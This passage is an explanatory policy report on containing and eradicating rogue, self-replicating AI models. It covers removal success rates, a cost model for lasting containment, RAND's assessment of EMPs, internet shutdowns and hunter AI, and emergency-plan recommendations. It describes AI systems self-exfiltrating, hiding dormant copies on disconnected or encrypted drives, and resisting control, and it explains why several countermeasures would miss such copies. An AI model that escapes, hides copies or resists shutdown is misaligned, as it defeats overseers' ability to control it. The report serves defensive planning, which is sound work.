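Targeted removal is the least disruptive option. Defenders delete the model from known machines, cancel its passwords and restore clean software. This works well when an incident is confined to one company with good records, but small failure rates add up over many machines. If defenders have a 99.9% chance of cleaning each machine, their chance of clearing all of a thousand machines is only 37%. At 99.99% per machine, it is 90%. These figures don't account for machines the defenders don't know about.

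Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that no copies remain, but that such a replacement is unlikely unless the damage has already come close to threatening human survival. A hidden weights file could still survive if people copied their old files onto the new machines, or if it was on a drive in a cupboard and only connected equipment was replaced.

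Leaving some containment in place indefinitely is the other way to be sure, for example by restoring power but keeping networks disconnected. Its cost grows every year. Let C be the yearly cost of the restrictions, p the chance that a copy survives, and H the harm a restart would do without them. Lifting the restrictions is worthwhile when

pλH < C

Suppose the restrictions cost $10 billion a year, a restart would do $1 trillion of harm and λ is 0.1. Authorities should then keep the restrictions in place until p falls below 10%. If p starts at 50%, that takes about a year of silence for the active replicator in the table but 22 years for the stored copy, even if restarts during containment would be visible.

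Preparation can let authorities lift restrictions much sooner than silence alone would. If better defences reduced the harm from a restart to $50 billion, the expected harm would be $2.5 billion a year even with p still at 50%, and authorities could lift the restrictions at once. All these figures are illustrative.

Lasting monitoring is therefore more practical than lasting containment for most systems, and it does not require anyone to know whether a copy survives. In the earlier example of a running copy that does $1 million of harm a year, cutting the average time to stop it from three months to a week would reduce the harm per restart from $250,000 to about $19,000. But monitoring works only while somebody funds it, as with the sinkholes that kept old botnets harmless, and a long quiet period makes it an obvious target for budget cuts.

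### Electromagnetic pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AI

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic action. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with global effect. All three are meant for an AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic threat.

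The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts this would work reliably. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and nobody can know the real effect without trying it. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate, and the pulses could cripple the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI.

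Stored copies would probably survive an electromagnetic pulse better than the machines that people depend on. Vermeer notes that long cables pick up more of the pulse and that the damage depends partly on whether a device is switched on. An unplugged drive inside a building is off and has no long cables attached, so the attack might destroy much of the power grid and leave the weights intact.

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop a rogue AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

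- Stopping the largest network operators from directing traffic would require control of nearly all of them, and most are probably outside the United States. A capable AI might also find other routes.
- Disabling the central servers of the system that turns web names into numerical addresses looks easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
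- Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the main groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Even a successful shutdown of the internet would only contain the AI, because it would not delete copies stored on disks. People would then have to organise the deletion of those copies without the internet.

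The third measure is to release specialised AI against the rogue system. "Digital vermin" would spread across computers and use up the processing power the rogue system needs, while a "hunter/killer" AI would find and delete it. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other two measures, but they are still speculative. A hunter might need as much freedom as its target, which could make it a second rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage would be open access to whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal computing power.

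Vermin would have no effect on a dormant copy because it uses no processing power. A hunter could in principle search disks for known weights, but like any other search, it would have difficulty with encrypted files and disconnected drives. Gruetzemacher, who peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, thinks both tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment, because they cannot immediately cut an AI off from what it needs.

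Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries. The paper excludes local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre, so its conclusion does not apply to an incident caught early.

### What an emergency plan should contain

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. The table extends their main recommendations to stored copies.

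| Recommendation | What it could mean for stored copies |
|---|---|
| Agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it | Treat missing or leaked weights as a warning sign |
| Set escalation rules and practise them | Name who decides that containment can end, and on what evidence |
| Consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers | Let staff report copies that their employer has not declared |
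| Prepare fast and flexible containment | Keep an up-to-date list of copies, passwords and cloud accounts |
| Protect weights better | Leave fewer places to search after an incident |

A response plan triggered only by harm would not apply while a stolen copy is still dormant. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a broader definition of an incident, which covers any event that weakens a claim in the developer's case that its system is safe for national security. If a developer had claimed that its weights were secure, losing a backup drive would count as an incident even if nobody had yet run the copy on it. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate emergency containment and later investigate the cause.

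*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) focuses preparation on the conditions in which people deploy an AI system, because researchers understand too little about how the system's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. But a stored copy's deployment conditions depend on whoever restarts it, so a developer cannot set them in advance.

Governments have only begun to plan for AI incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. According to The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no US federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

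### Eradication or long-term management

Anthropic's researchers do not expect defenders to eliminate every self-replicating model. After their experiments with cheap household devices, Zhou and Freeman warned that such a replicator could not be shut off from any central point. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's advice to make systems harder for replicators to infect and to prepare for a world where they are "here to stay". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life, and wants national AI strategy to centre on resilience and risk management.

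Eradication can mean stopping every running copy or destroying every stored one, and the first is much easier. If a population of replicators would double every five days without interference, defenders would have to stop the average copy within about a week to prevent further growth. Fixing vulnerable devices would slow the spread and give defenders more time. But if the model's weights were public, anyone could start a new population even after every running copy had been stopped.

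| System | Sensible aim |
|---|---|
| Dangerous closed model, all copies with known custodians | Eradicate, unless its research value justifies strict custody |
| Stolen closed model, not yet published | Recover or destroy copies quickly, and prepare for a leak |
| Open-weight model used for crime | Manage the harm |
| Slow replicator built on public weights | Eliminate running copies where possible, and keep monitoring |
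| Text agents that use commercial models | Close accounts, and expect new versions |
| Very capable system that resists control | Attempt eradication, and plan for its return |

A campaign to destroy every copy of an open-weight model or text agent would take money from measures that reduce the harm of each restart. It could also require searching millions of private computers, most of them owned by people who had done nothing wrong.

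Accepting long-term management is more dangerous when a system could do irreversible harm the first time it restarts. Defenders cannot learn from repeated attacks if the first one is catastrophic, so even an expensive search can be worthwhile if it has a good chance of finding the last copy. That chance is highest during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has escaped but has not yet spread to other infrastructure. Authorities that miss this window would have to keep searching for stored copies while building defences that assume at least one remains.
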